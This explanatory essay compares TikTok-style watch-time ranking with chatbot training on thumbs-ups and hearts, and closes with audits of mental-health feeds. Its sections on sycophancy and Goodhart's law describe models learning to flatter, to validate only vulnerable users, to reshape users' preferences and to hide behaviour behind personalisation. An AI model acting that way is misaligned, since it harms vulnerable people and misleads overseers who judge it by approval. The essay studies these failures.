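# What the misreading of watch time teaches about training chatbots on user approval

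## How feeds read attention and how chatbots are trained on approval

Short-video apps such as TikTok and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT both depend on records of what their users do. A video app logs how long each person watches and uses those times to decide what to show next. A chatbot company logs ratings, such as a thumbs-up under a reply, and whether people return. It can use both to train its models and to decide which model to release. These records are proxies, which are easily measured quantities that a company uses in place of what it actually wants, such as viewing time in place of interest or a thumbs-up in place of a good answer.

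A proxy such as watch time or user approval can work for most people and fail for some. A video feed that counts watch time as interest can show a distressed person more distressing videos because they lingered on earlier ones. A chatbot rewarded for users' approval can become more flattering, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did after an April 2025 update that the company later withdrew.

### From seconds watched to the next video

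The feeds on TikTok and its Chinese competitor Kuaishou fill the screen with one video at a time and start each one without a click, so clicks reveal little about what a person likes. Likes, comments and shares reveal more, but they are sparse, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out, while almost every video shown yields a watch time. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls watch time the primary engagement signal in short-video feeds. Engagement means any logged use of a product, including watch time, session length, messages sent and return visits. Dwell time is a narrower term for how long a person stays on one item, such as the seconds before the next swipe.

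Ranking by watch time works as a loop. The app shows a video and logs the seconds watched. A model trained on many such records then uses what the app knows about the person, the session and each candidate video to predict how long this person would watch each candidate. The app sorts the candidates by predicted watch time and shows the top one. Suppose the model predicts 9 seconds for a cooking clip, 14 for a football clip and 31 for a video about loneliness. The app shows the video about loneliness, the person watches for 28 seconds, and the app adds that figure to the log used for the next predictions. Only the order of the predictions affects what the app shows, so a model that overestimated every video by five seconds would produce the same feed.

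In practice, feeds combine watch time with other signals. TikTok (2023) describes a system that weights many factors to rank videos by how likely a user is to be interested in them, and gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* summarises a New York Times report on an internal TikTok document. The article lists likes, comments and the portion of a video watched as inputs, and retention and time spent as the priorities.

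Raw watch time also needs interpretation, because ten seconds is nearly the whole of a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. Liu and colleagues therefore divide watch time by the video's length. They count a ratio below 0.3 as an early exit, 0.3 to 0.9 as a partial view, 0.9 to 1.1 as a completion, and anything higher as "overplay". The Kuaishou data used in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) has a cruder yes-or-no measure, the "long view", which is a view that lasts more than about 18 seconds or reaches the end. These adjustments correct for length but don't show why the person stayed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a deliberate replay from a video that looped on its own.

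A person in distress may keep watching a video about self-harm because it alarms them, because it describes how they feel, or because they hope it will help. None of these reasons means they want more such videos. The log records only how long they watched, so the system can treat a passing state as a lasting interest. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) examines this risk on TikTok.

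### From a thumbs-up to a training label

A chatbot writes its replies rather than choosing them from a stock of existing items. Its makers train it in roughly three stages, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard pipeline. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate selected examples of prompts with good responses. The last stage uses judgements about which replies are better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version of this stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

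The score is the reward signal, and a company normally combines several. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. For example, a company might use two signals, one for quality as experts judge it and one for the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. A candid reply scores 0.9 on quality and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.78 to 0.72. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though each reply's quality and approval scores are unchanged.

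Training produces far more replies than people could rate, so companies build a reward model, a second model that learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate new replies. One common kind, often called a preference model, learns from comparisons. Annotators, who are usually paid and follow written guidelines, pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give that reply the higher score. In the usual formula, the larger the gap between the two scores, the closer to 1 the predicted probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred.

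Ratings from ordinary users are different, because a person who presses a thumbs-up has seen one reply and has no other to compare it with. This kind of rating is an approval signal, a mark that a user deliberately gives a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain how they turned approval signals into a reward at Meta, where users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, or "Love Reaction". Each training example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's reply, and a label: 1 if the user had left a heart, 0 if not. Because about one message in a thousand receives a heart, Han and colleagues artificially raised the share of hearts to 100,000 in a training set of a million.

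They trained a reward model, P[Love], on these examples to output the probability *p* that a reply will receive a heart. The training penalty is −log *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0, so training pushes the model to give high probabilities to the kinds of reply that people have marked with a heart and low ones to the rest. Thumbs can supply labels in the same way, with a thumbs-down as an explicit negative. In the heart data, though, a 0 mostly means that the user didn't react. A reply gets the same label whether the user found it useless or found it excellent but didn't react. Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns down a request.

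The chatbot then trained against the reward model. It wrote four candidate replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, while a penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and P[Love] had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Users didn't have to read or rate these replies, and their original reactions influenced the replies only through the patterns the reward model had extracted.

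### Three uses of user data

A company can use the same ratings and visits in three quite separate ways, and public discussion of ChatGPT has often run them together.

User data can serve as a reward in training, as at Meta. OpenAI's April 2025 update also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This is the most direct use of user data because it changes the model's own parameters, over many small steps (about 10,000 in Han and colleagues' work). If the rating favours a feature of a reply that has little to do with quality, each step can push the chatbot a little further towards that feature.

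Companies can also use data from users to choose between models they have already trained. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. OpenAI says it compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one version stood out in the tests before the April update because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Coming back daily is a retention signal, a record of whether users return. The period measured varies. Han and colleagues count a Meta AI user as retained if the person is active between 8 and 14 days after the first day of use.

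Retention works better for this kind of comparison than as a training reward. A thumbs-up applies to a particular reply, but a visit the following week could reflect any of dozens of replies or none. Han and colleagues warn that signals like retention are much harder to predict from what a model writes. But a company can leave return visits out of the reward and still release whichever candidate brings people back most often. Retention then affects which model the public gets, though the company is choosing among only a few candidates.

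Han and colleagues recommend using P[Love] both as a training reward and as a gate that blocks the release of any model likely to earn fewer hearts. Such a gate would miss the same faults as the reward, so a model that had become too eager to please would pass it easily. The researchers recognise part of this problem, saying that P[Love] alone would give too much weight to positive tone and should be used alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

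Finally, user data can be a business target. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It says it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes a return shows that the product was useful. That may be true, but habit or dependence would produce the same data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo of October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

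A target affects a model indirectly, through what managers ask for and which test results they count as good. But there can be few steps between the target and training. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They take this to mean relying more on data that include one-click feedback. OpenAI's own posts confirm the thumbs-based reward and the measures in its A/B tests, while the evidence for the growth goal and Altman's instruction is press reporting on internal documents.

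Approval and retention tend to move together. At Meta, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that a user would still be active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. Han and colleagues adjusted for first-day chatbot use and other factors, but the result is still a correlation. People who already liked the product may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return. Neither approval nor retention shows that the chatbot benefited anyone.

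### Sycophancy

The failure people most often connect with approval training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give an example from the April 2025 version of ChatGPT. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". A candid chatbot would have replied that few people are likely to pay for soggy cereal, and that the user should look for evidence of demand before spending money.

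Some sycophancy is easy to detect because the question has a right answer. Researchers ask a model a medical or mathematical question, object to its correct answer, and record whether the model changes it. Personal advice rarely has a right answer, so Yang and colleagues use the idea of social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's desired self-image too much. Its signs include offering comforting validation, hesitating to give direct guidance, and accepting a premise that should have been challenged.

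Approval training does not account for every sycophantic reply. Yang and colleagues tested three openly documented models at each stage of their training and found that, after supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. In their tests of 13 versions from five model families, deference to a claim in the prompt was present straight after pre-training. Dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent at that point but appeared in every version that had gone through later training.

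The results conflict in one respect, since the pre-trained models that Yang and colleagues tested quite readily gave up correct answers when challenged. Yao and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed in this way partly because researchers prompted pre-trained models differently. Both studies used fairly small models, and after pre-training, the three that Yang and colleagues examined learned from published datasets, not from thumbs ratings by users of a live product. The findings therefore leave open how much a company adds when it rewards a model directly for those ratings, but they make it likely that such a reward acts on a tendency already present from earlier training.

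A feed's predictions and a chatbot's training thus both use what users did to decide what those users will see. The feed can fail by treating a distressed person's attention as a request for more. Which features of that failure recur when a company trains or selects a chatbot based on approval and return visits?

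## Why a signal that works on average can fail a minority

Five features of the feed's failure might recur in a chatbot that a company trains or selects on approval and return visits:

- The signal has several causes. A long view or a thumbs-up can come from something other than the interest or the good answer it stands for.
- The misreading falls on a minority, while the company measures success by averages.
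- The system's output shapes the next signal, because what people watch or read can change their mood, their views and what they do next.
- The signal arrives before the harm. The app logs the seconds watched at once, but damage may take weeks to appear.
- The same signal both trains the system and judges it, so a fault in the signal can escape the test that should catch it.

### One signal, several causes

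The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart's law" for cases where optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a reward model's score for a reply is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Replies that score 2 points above the mean will then, on average, be only 1 point above the mean in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This works better than choosing at random,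 but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system into conditions where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. People may rightly rate a warm reply above a cold one, but a model trained hard for warmth may write replies far warmer than any in the ratings it learned from, and nobody knows whether warmth still goes with quality at that level. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy, or on something linked to it, in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. A chatbot that ended every reply by asking for a thumbs-up would get more of them without giving better answers. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as a video maker who pads a clip because the feed ranks videos with longer views higher.

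*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional case is not what Goodhart's original law described. The second objection matters here because a distressed person's viewing can mislead a feed from the first video, before any optimisation has weakened the link between watching and interest. Across all users, that link may remain strong.

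The case that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause fits better. The proxy depends on both the goal and another factor, *X*, that the designer has left out. If *X* behaves like random error, it only makes the proxy noisier. For a distressed viewer, however, *X* may push watch time in the same direction on every video about self-harm, so collecting more of that person's watch times would make the system more confident without making it more accurate. Approval has extra causes too. People may press thumbs-up because an answer was right, took their side in a quarrel, or made them feel better.

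The damage such errors do depends partly on their size. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure too hard becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap is very large. Long tails favour the strong form. Their result concerns very heavy optimisation and doesn't describe any particular product, but it gives reason to worry about rare, extreme errors even when the typical error is small.

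*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines another cause in detail. It gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The paper models each user as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to the item in front of it and a reflective one that looks ahead. It treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

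After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self carries on regardless with probability *p*, which the researchers call "moreishness". If a wanted item is worth *v* on average and the time it takes is worth *W*, a person who uses the platform can expect:

- session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

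The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the ones they went on to watch anyway. In an invented example with *v* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0, the person watches five items and gains 5. The platform could then make either of two changes, and the session log would show nine items in both cases. If it finds content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising *q* to 8/9, the gain rises to 9. If it instead finds more compulsive content, raising *p* to 0.8, the gain falls to 1 because the person didn't want the last four items.

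Once *p* passes 5/6 in this case, a visit leaves the user worse off overall, and a person who foresees this stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the longest sessions come at exactly the point where the user gains nothing. Engagement would climb steadily and then collapse, even though the platform's only aim in the model is to make its users happy. A well-meaning outsider who re-ranked the feed using the same behavioural data would make the same mistake.

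Long sessions can mislead even without impulsiveness, as when someone sits through a series of instructional videos because no short one was available. A chatbot that draws out an answer over several messages could raise engagement in the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement serves people nearly as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. But they object to assuming that those conditions hold, and suggest checking with surveys, which yield far less data than behaviour does but can show whether engagement and satisfaction rise together.

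The model covers only part of the problem with distressed viewers. It assumes that unwanted viewing wastes time but does no other harm, and that the content doesn't change the viewer. Someone may also watch videos about self-harm deliberately, unlike a person who absent-mindedly reaches for another crisp.

### A minority inside the average

An invented example shows how average approval can look good while a few users fare badly. When users describe a risky plan, a chatbot can give a candid reply that points out the danger or a validating reply that praises the plan. Two per cent of users are vulnerable, meaning that validation may lead them to act on the plan. Both they and the other 98 per cent approve of candid replies 60 per cent of the time. The vulnerable users approve of validating replies 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for everyone else.

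Validating everyone gets an average approval of 0.98 × 55 + 0.02 × 95 = 55.8 per cent, less than the 60 per cent for candour. Training on approval would therefore favour candour if the chatbot had to treat everyone alike. But if it could validate only the vulnerable and be candid with the rest, average approval would rise to 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 95 = 60.7 per cent. That is the highest score available, and reaching it requires validating the people whom validation is most likely to hurt.

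The harmful policy wins only if the model can tell users apart, at least roughly. Validating a particular person raises expected approval whenever the chance that they are vulnerable exceeds one in eight, because 0.125 × 95 + 0.875 × 55 = 60. Even a turn of phrase that makes vulnerability more likely could be enough. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model in simulated training could learn this targeting when only 2 per cent of users were "gameable", meaning that they would rate a harmful reply highly.

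A company comparing the two versions would see approval rise from 60 to 60.7 per cent. It would need about 39,000 ratings of each version to put that difference two standard errors above zero, which a large company could collect. The result would look like a modest improvement, because slightly better answers for everyone could also raise approval by 0.7 points. Splitting the ratings by group wouldn't reveal the problem, since approval among the vulnerable has risen from 60 to 95 per cent. The company would have to read the replies or measure something other than approval to see the harm. With a million users, 20,000 people would receive the validating replies.

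The best policy changes if everyone slightly prefers flattery, so that 62 per cent of the majority approve of validating replies instead of 55 per cent.

| Policy | Average approval if 55% of the majority approve of validation | Average approval if 62% of the majority approve of validation |
|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Validating with everyone | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Validating only with the vulnerable 2% | 60.7% | 60.7% |

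When users in general slightly prefer flattery, the chatbot scores highest by validating everyone, so it no longer has to identify who is vulnerable. Vulnerable users still receive dangerous replies, but so do journalists, employees and anyone who tests the product with an obviously bad idea, which makes the failure widespread and easy to notice. If only a few people have a strong preference for flattery, the chatbot can fail them in ways that averages and casual testing miss.

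A model that cannot tell users apart can still go wrong when the majority is nearly indifferent. In this example, validating everyone gets higher average approval than candour once the majority's approval of validation reaches about 59.3 per cent. Most people would still slightly prefer candour, but the 2 per cent would prefer validation strongly enough to outweigh them.

### Output that shapes the next signal

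The example treats each person's preferences as fixed, but a feed or chatbot may change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender whose operator judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because it changes its audience, for instance by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict.

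*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards under one fixed scoring rule. In this model, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates conspiracy content at −100, but once it has won him over, he rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first step, gets it back on the second and comes out ahead from the third onwards. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders which use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement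 have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the person's state at that moment.

Letting a different version of the person do the scoring creates other problems. Suppose designers learn a therapy chatbot's reward from what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. If designers use his judgement at the end instead, the chatbot can score well by changing him into someone who approves. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training language models on human ratings to this second arrangement, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have affected them.

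People go to tutors and therapists in order to change, so forbidding all influence isn't a satisfactory answer. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Each either risked rewarding influence people might not want or was so cautious that the best policy in many settings was to do nothing.

The loop can also run without anything resembling a strategy. A feed shows a sad person a sad video, which makes them sadder, and they linger longer on the next one. A chatbot tells an uncertain person that their plan is brilliant, and they return more committed to it and more inclined to approve of further praise. In each case, the system has helped produce the signal it then treats as evidence of what the person wants.

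### Signals that arrive before the harm

Clickbait is a simple case of a signal that comes too early, because readers click on a misleading headline before the content disappoints them. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that optimizes only one step ahead will always promote clickbait if doing so raises immediate engagement, even when it gradually destroys users' trust. Optimizing over a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored it.

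But a longer horizon also allows slower kinds of influence. Converting Bob brings a gain only from the third step, so a system that looked one step ahead would not try to convert him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a click, because a person can rate advice to leave a job or confront a relative seconds after reading it, before they learn how it turned out. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons user feedback can reward harmful replies, along with a taste for validation and users' inability to see everything a chatbot has done. Return visits come later, so they can reflect some delayed harm if it makes people leave, but not dependence, which also brings people back.

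### Judging a system by its own training signal

In the invented example, the version that validates the vulnerable 2 per cent would win a release test based on approval, just as an over-eager model would pass one based on predicted hearts. Krueger and colleagues also warn that a system can learn something from the selection step that it did not learn in training.

An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn that behaviour, and hidden if not. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be harmless for years and then matter because an engineer changes the training method, even though the score stays the same.

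One of their experiments tests this with a simple game in which an agent can give up half a point at each step to gain a full point at the next. Training rewarded only the current step, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. These agents often learned to give up the half point, although the measure of success was still the reward on a single step.

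Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Adding the outer loop made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. Because the researchers built these reader responses into the simulation, the experiment shows that selection can speed up such a shift, not that it does so in any real feed. They also tried moving the systems between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

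Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that routinely retraining and tuning a recommender could act as an outer loop that favours versions that influence users over the long term in profitable ways. Choosing which chatbot to release based on return visits has the same structure, but it is probably a much weaker form of selection. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the unwanted behaviour was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection, whereas a company might compare a few candidates every few months.

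### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed selects from existing videos, while a chatbot writes its replies. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that a party host cannot engineer crisps to maximise how many the guests eat, but that a platform choosing from a vast supply of content comes close to doing so. A chatbot comes closer still, since it can write a new sentence for one person's circumstances. Moderators can remove a harmful video for everyone, but a harmful reply may exist in only one conversation. Writing replies also has an advantage, because a chatbot can keep the warmth of a validating reply and add the warning it lacks, whereas a feed can only show a video as it is or choose another.

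Watch time is recorded for every view, whereas users choose whether to rate a reply. That choice should filter out some accidents, but it also makes the results depend on who leaves ratings. In the invented example, suppose that vulnerable users rated replies seven times as often as everyone else. They would still be 2 per cent of users but would supply 12.5 per cent of the ratings. Validating everyone would then earn as much approval as candour, and if vulnerable users rated any more often, it would earn more, even if the model couldn't tell users apart. A small group that rates more often could thus change how the chatbot treats everybody.

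The systems also adapt on different timescales. A few long views may change what a feed shows someone minutes later, within the same session. Training on ratings takes weeks or months and changes a model that all its users share. A distressed user's thumbs-up therefore has almost no effect, through training, on the next reply they receive, but together with thousands of others it can affect replies to people who have never rated anything. A new user could receive a harmful reply to their first message because the model has learned from earlier users which replies people who write like that tend to rate highly.

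Context and memory narrow this difference. A chatbot adjusts to what a person has said earlier in the conversation without changing its parameters, and a memory feature can carry details from one conversation into the next. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, but it may have a good deal of information about a user. They warn that personalisation could hide harmful behaviour that appears only for people with a certain profile, much as a planted trigger would.

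Watch times alone cannot separate fear from enjoyment, but a person may tell a chatbot that they are frightened. Williams and colleagues argue that an outside judge could often easily recognise a harmful reply, whatever rating the user gave it, and they give the example of a therapy chatbot encouraging a dangerous habit. In such a case the chatbot has the information it needs to respond well, so if it responds badly, the fault may lie in what training rewarded.

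That difference is one of degree. A feed can also use a video's subject or a person's searches, and a distressed person may tell a chatbot nothing about how they feel. Better information does not by itself make a chatbot safer. In the 2 per cent example, the words that reveal a person's vulnerability could prompt a careful reply, but they also allow a model trained on approval to single that person out for validation.

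## Audits of video feeds

Outsiders cannot inspect TikTok's ranking system, so researchers test it with sock-puppet audits. They open new accounts, have a person or a program scroll through the feed by fixed rules, and record the videos that appear. If two groups of accounts behave identically except in how long they watch certain videos, a consistent difference between their feeds is the effect of watch time.

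### The UCLA audit of TikTok

Jamie and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 30 new accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. Each account had its own device profile and a US internet address. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half searched for help, using phrases such as "mental health advice". Every account watched seven videos after each of its two searches and never searched again.

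The accounts then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the "For You" page, TikTok's main feed. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged from a screenshot and the accompanying text whether each video concerned mental health. The researchers used three patterns of behaviour, with five accounts for each combination of search and behaviour:

- Lingering accounts gave every video about seven seconds, then watched the mental-health videos for 25 seconds more and skipped the rest.
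- Avoiding accounts did the reverse, skipping mental-health videos after seven seconds and watching everything else for 25 seconds more.
- Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

No account liked a video or followed anyone. Over the week, mental-health videos made up these shares of what the accounts saw:

| Behaviour | After searching in distress | After searching for help |
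|---|---|---|
| Lingering | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Passive | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Avoiding | 12.6% | 10.9% |

All the groups had similar levels on the first day. The lingering accounts' share climbed for several days before levelling off, while the other accounts' share dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low. The best measure of the effect of lingering is the gap between lingering and passive accounts, because avoiding accounts also lingered, but on other subjects. Jamie and colleagues infer from the passive accounts that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. They may be right, but every account in the audit searched, so there is no comparison group to show how many such videos a new user would get without searching.

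The wording of the search made little difference to the amount of mental-health content, but Jamie and colleagues report that it changed the mix. Lingering accounts that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had searched in distress saw the opposite. Potentially harmful videos made up 18 per cent of everything shown to the first group and 27 per cent for the second. However, the paper's appendix also gives a count for the feed alone, excluding videos watched after searching, in which potentially harmful videos made up about 42 per cent for both groups. Feed videos were about 95 per cent of the total, so the two counts cannot both be right as defined. Both counts show a much higher share of potentially harmful videos for lingering accounts than for avoiding ones, but only the first shows a benefit from having searched for help.

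"Potentially harmful" is also a broad label. Its largest categories were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity" (cheerful messages that dismiss real distress). Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common but appeared in every behaviour group. Trying to avoid potentially harmful videos offered limited protection, since at least 98.5 per cent of daily sessions in each group included one.

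One person checked the labels by classifying a random sample of 100 videos. The model's F1 score for potentially harmful videos was about 65 per cent. A high score requires finding most of the target videos with few false alarms. For mental-health videos in general, the model missed none in the sample, but only 63 per cent of those it flagged were about mental health. The true share of mental-health videos in the lingering accounts' feeds was therefore probably below 45 per cent. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the same model labelled all of them.

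### Amnesty International's tests

For *Driven into the darkness* (2023), Amnesty International had run a similar audit with its technical partners, the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics. The researchers set up 40 automated TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the audit ended, leaving 31 to analyse. Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. The only signal of interest was watching a video twice if its description contained a term from a set list.

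One group of accounts rewatched videos that matched any of 150 mental-health terms. A second group started with the same list but switched halfway to 64 terms that the researchers associated with openly depressive or self-harm content. A mixed group rewatched both mental-health videos and general ones, on subjects such as comedy, animals and travel. A control group rewatched only the general videos.

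In the two US groups that rewatched only mental-health videos, such videos peaked at 40 to 55 per cent of the feed between the fifth and eighth days. They stayed below 10 per cent in both the control group and the mixed group. The mixed group's result suggests that lingering on sad videos fills a feed with them mainly when a person lingers on little else. If so, someone who has lost other interests because of low mood would be more exposed than someone who watches the same sad videos among many others.

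Reviewers also examined 540 of the recommended videos by hand, with three people judging each one. They classed 17 per cent of the videos from the first day as potentially harmful, and 44 per cent of those from the tenth. Their categories of potential harm ranged from plain accounts of living with depression to instructions for suicide. Mild videos were included because they may do harm in large numbers. Amnesty International acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical tests, and that the same terms were used both to steer the accounts and to measure the result.

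In a smaller test, a researcher scrolled by hand on one account each for Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, rewatching anything sad. Within about 20 minutes, more than half of the videos on all three accounts were related to mental health struggles. It is plausible that these feeds changed faster than those of the automated accounts, because a person can recognise sadness in music or a face and the automated accounts could not. However, three accounts without a control group are weak evidence of how quickly feeds usually change.

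Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a second round of tests, done in France in July and August 2025. A researcher ran three accounts by hand, again posing as 13-year-olds, and watched sad or mental-health videos twice while skipping the rest. Sad videos appeared in all three feeds within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. Within 20 minutes, almost everything in the feeds concerned mental health. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared in all three feeds in under three hours, and two of the feeds later included videos that stated or alluded to suicide methods.

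The automated part of the French tests isolated the effect of an account's viewing history from that of its later behaviour. Researchers had ten new accounts replay between 150 and 393 videos from the history of one hand-run account, each for the original length of time. Two more accounts watched only harmless videos. After a 30-minute pause, the researchers collected 201 recommendations for each account without sending TikTok any further viewing data. Sad videos made up almost 13 per cent of the recommendations when they were 4.9 per cent of the replayed history, and 16 per cent when they were 7.6 per cent of it.

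The first five minutes on the hand-run accounts show that some of those sad videos would have appeared anyway, so "13 per cent out for 5 per cent in" overstates what the viewing caused. The replayed histories also differed in length as well as content. Still, the sad videos had fewer views than the harmless ones, which makes it less likely that TikTok recommended them simply because they were popular. The response to videos about self-harm was weaker, perhaps because TikTok's moderation holds back the most dangerous material, or because the researchers had too few such videos to replay, as some had disappeared from the app by then.

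### TikTok's replies

TikTok did not comment on the French findings before Amnesty International published them. Its later statement appears in Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*, an article about the researchers who ran the automated accounts. The company called the work an experiment "designed to reach a predetermined result" and said 95 per cent of the videos shown to the accounts were unrelated to self-harm. It also said it removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone sees them.

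The 95 per cent figure leaves out videos that are sad or depressive but don't mention self-harm. Together with videos that do mention it, these reached 21.4 per cent of recommendations in the automated test. The complaint about unrealistic behaviour is stronger, since few teenagers rewatch every sad video and skip everything else. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the Northeastern researchers, said the results might differ in the United States because TikTok may spend more on moderating content in English.

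Earlier in 2025, TikTok had answered questions about what it had changed since the first report. Amnesty International (2025) describes the exchange, in which the company denied that it is aware of users' emotional states or uses them to recommend videos. That denial is compatible with the audits, because a model that predicts watch time can recommend sad videos to a sad person without any estimate of the person's mood.

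TikTok also said that it uses machine learning to avoid showing runs of similar videos on themes that break no rule but could be a problem when seen repeatedly. In its 2024 risk assessment under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the company conceded that such "concentrated content" may harm some viewers, and gave extreme dieting as an example. Amnesty International saw no sign that videos were being spaced out on the French accounts it ran by hand. The audits cannot show whether the feeds would have been more concentrated without this system.

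### How much watch time counts

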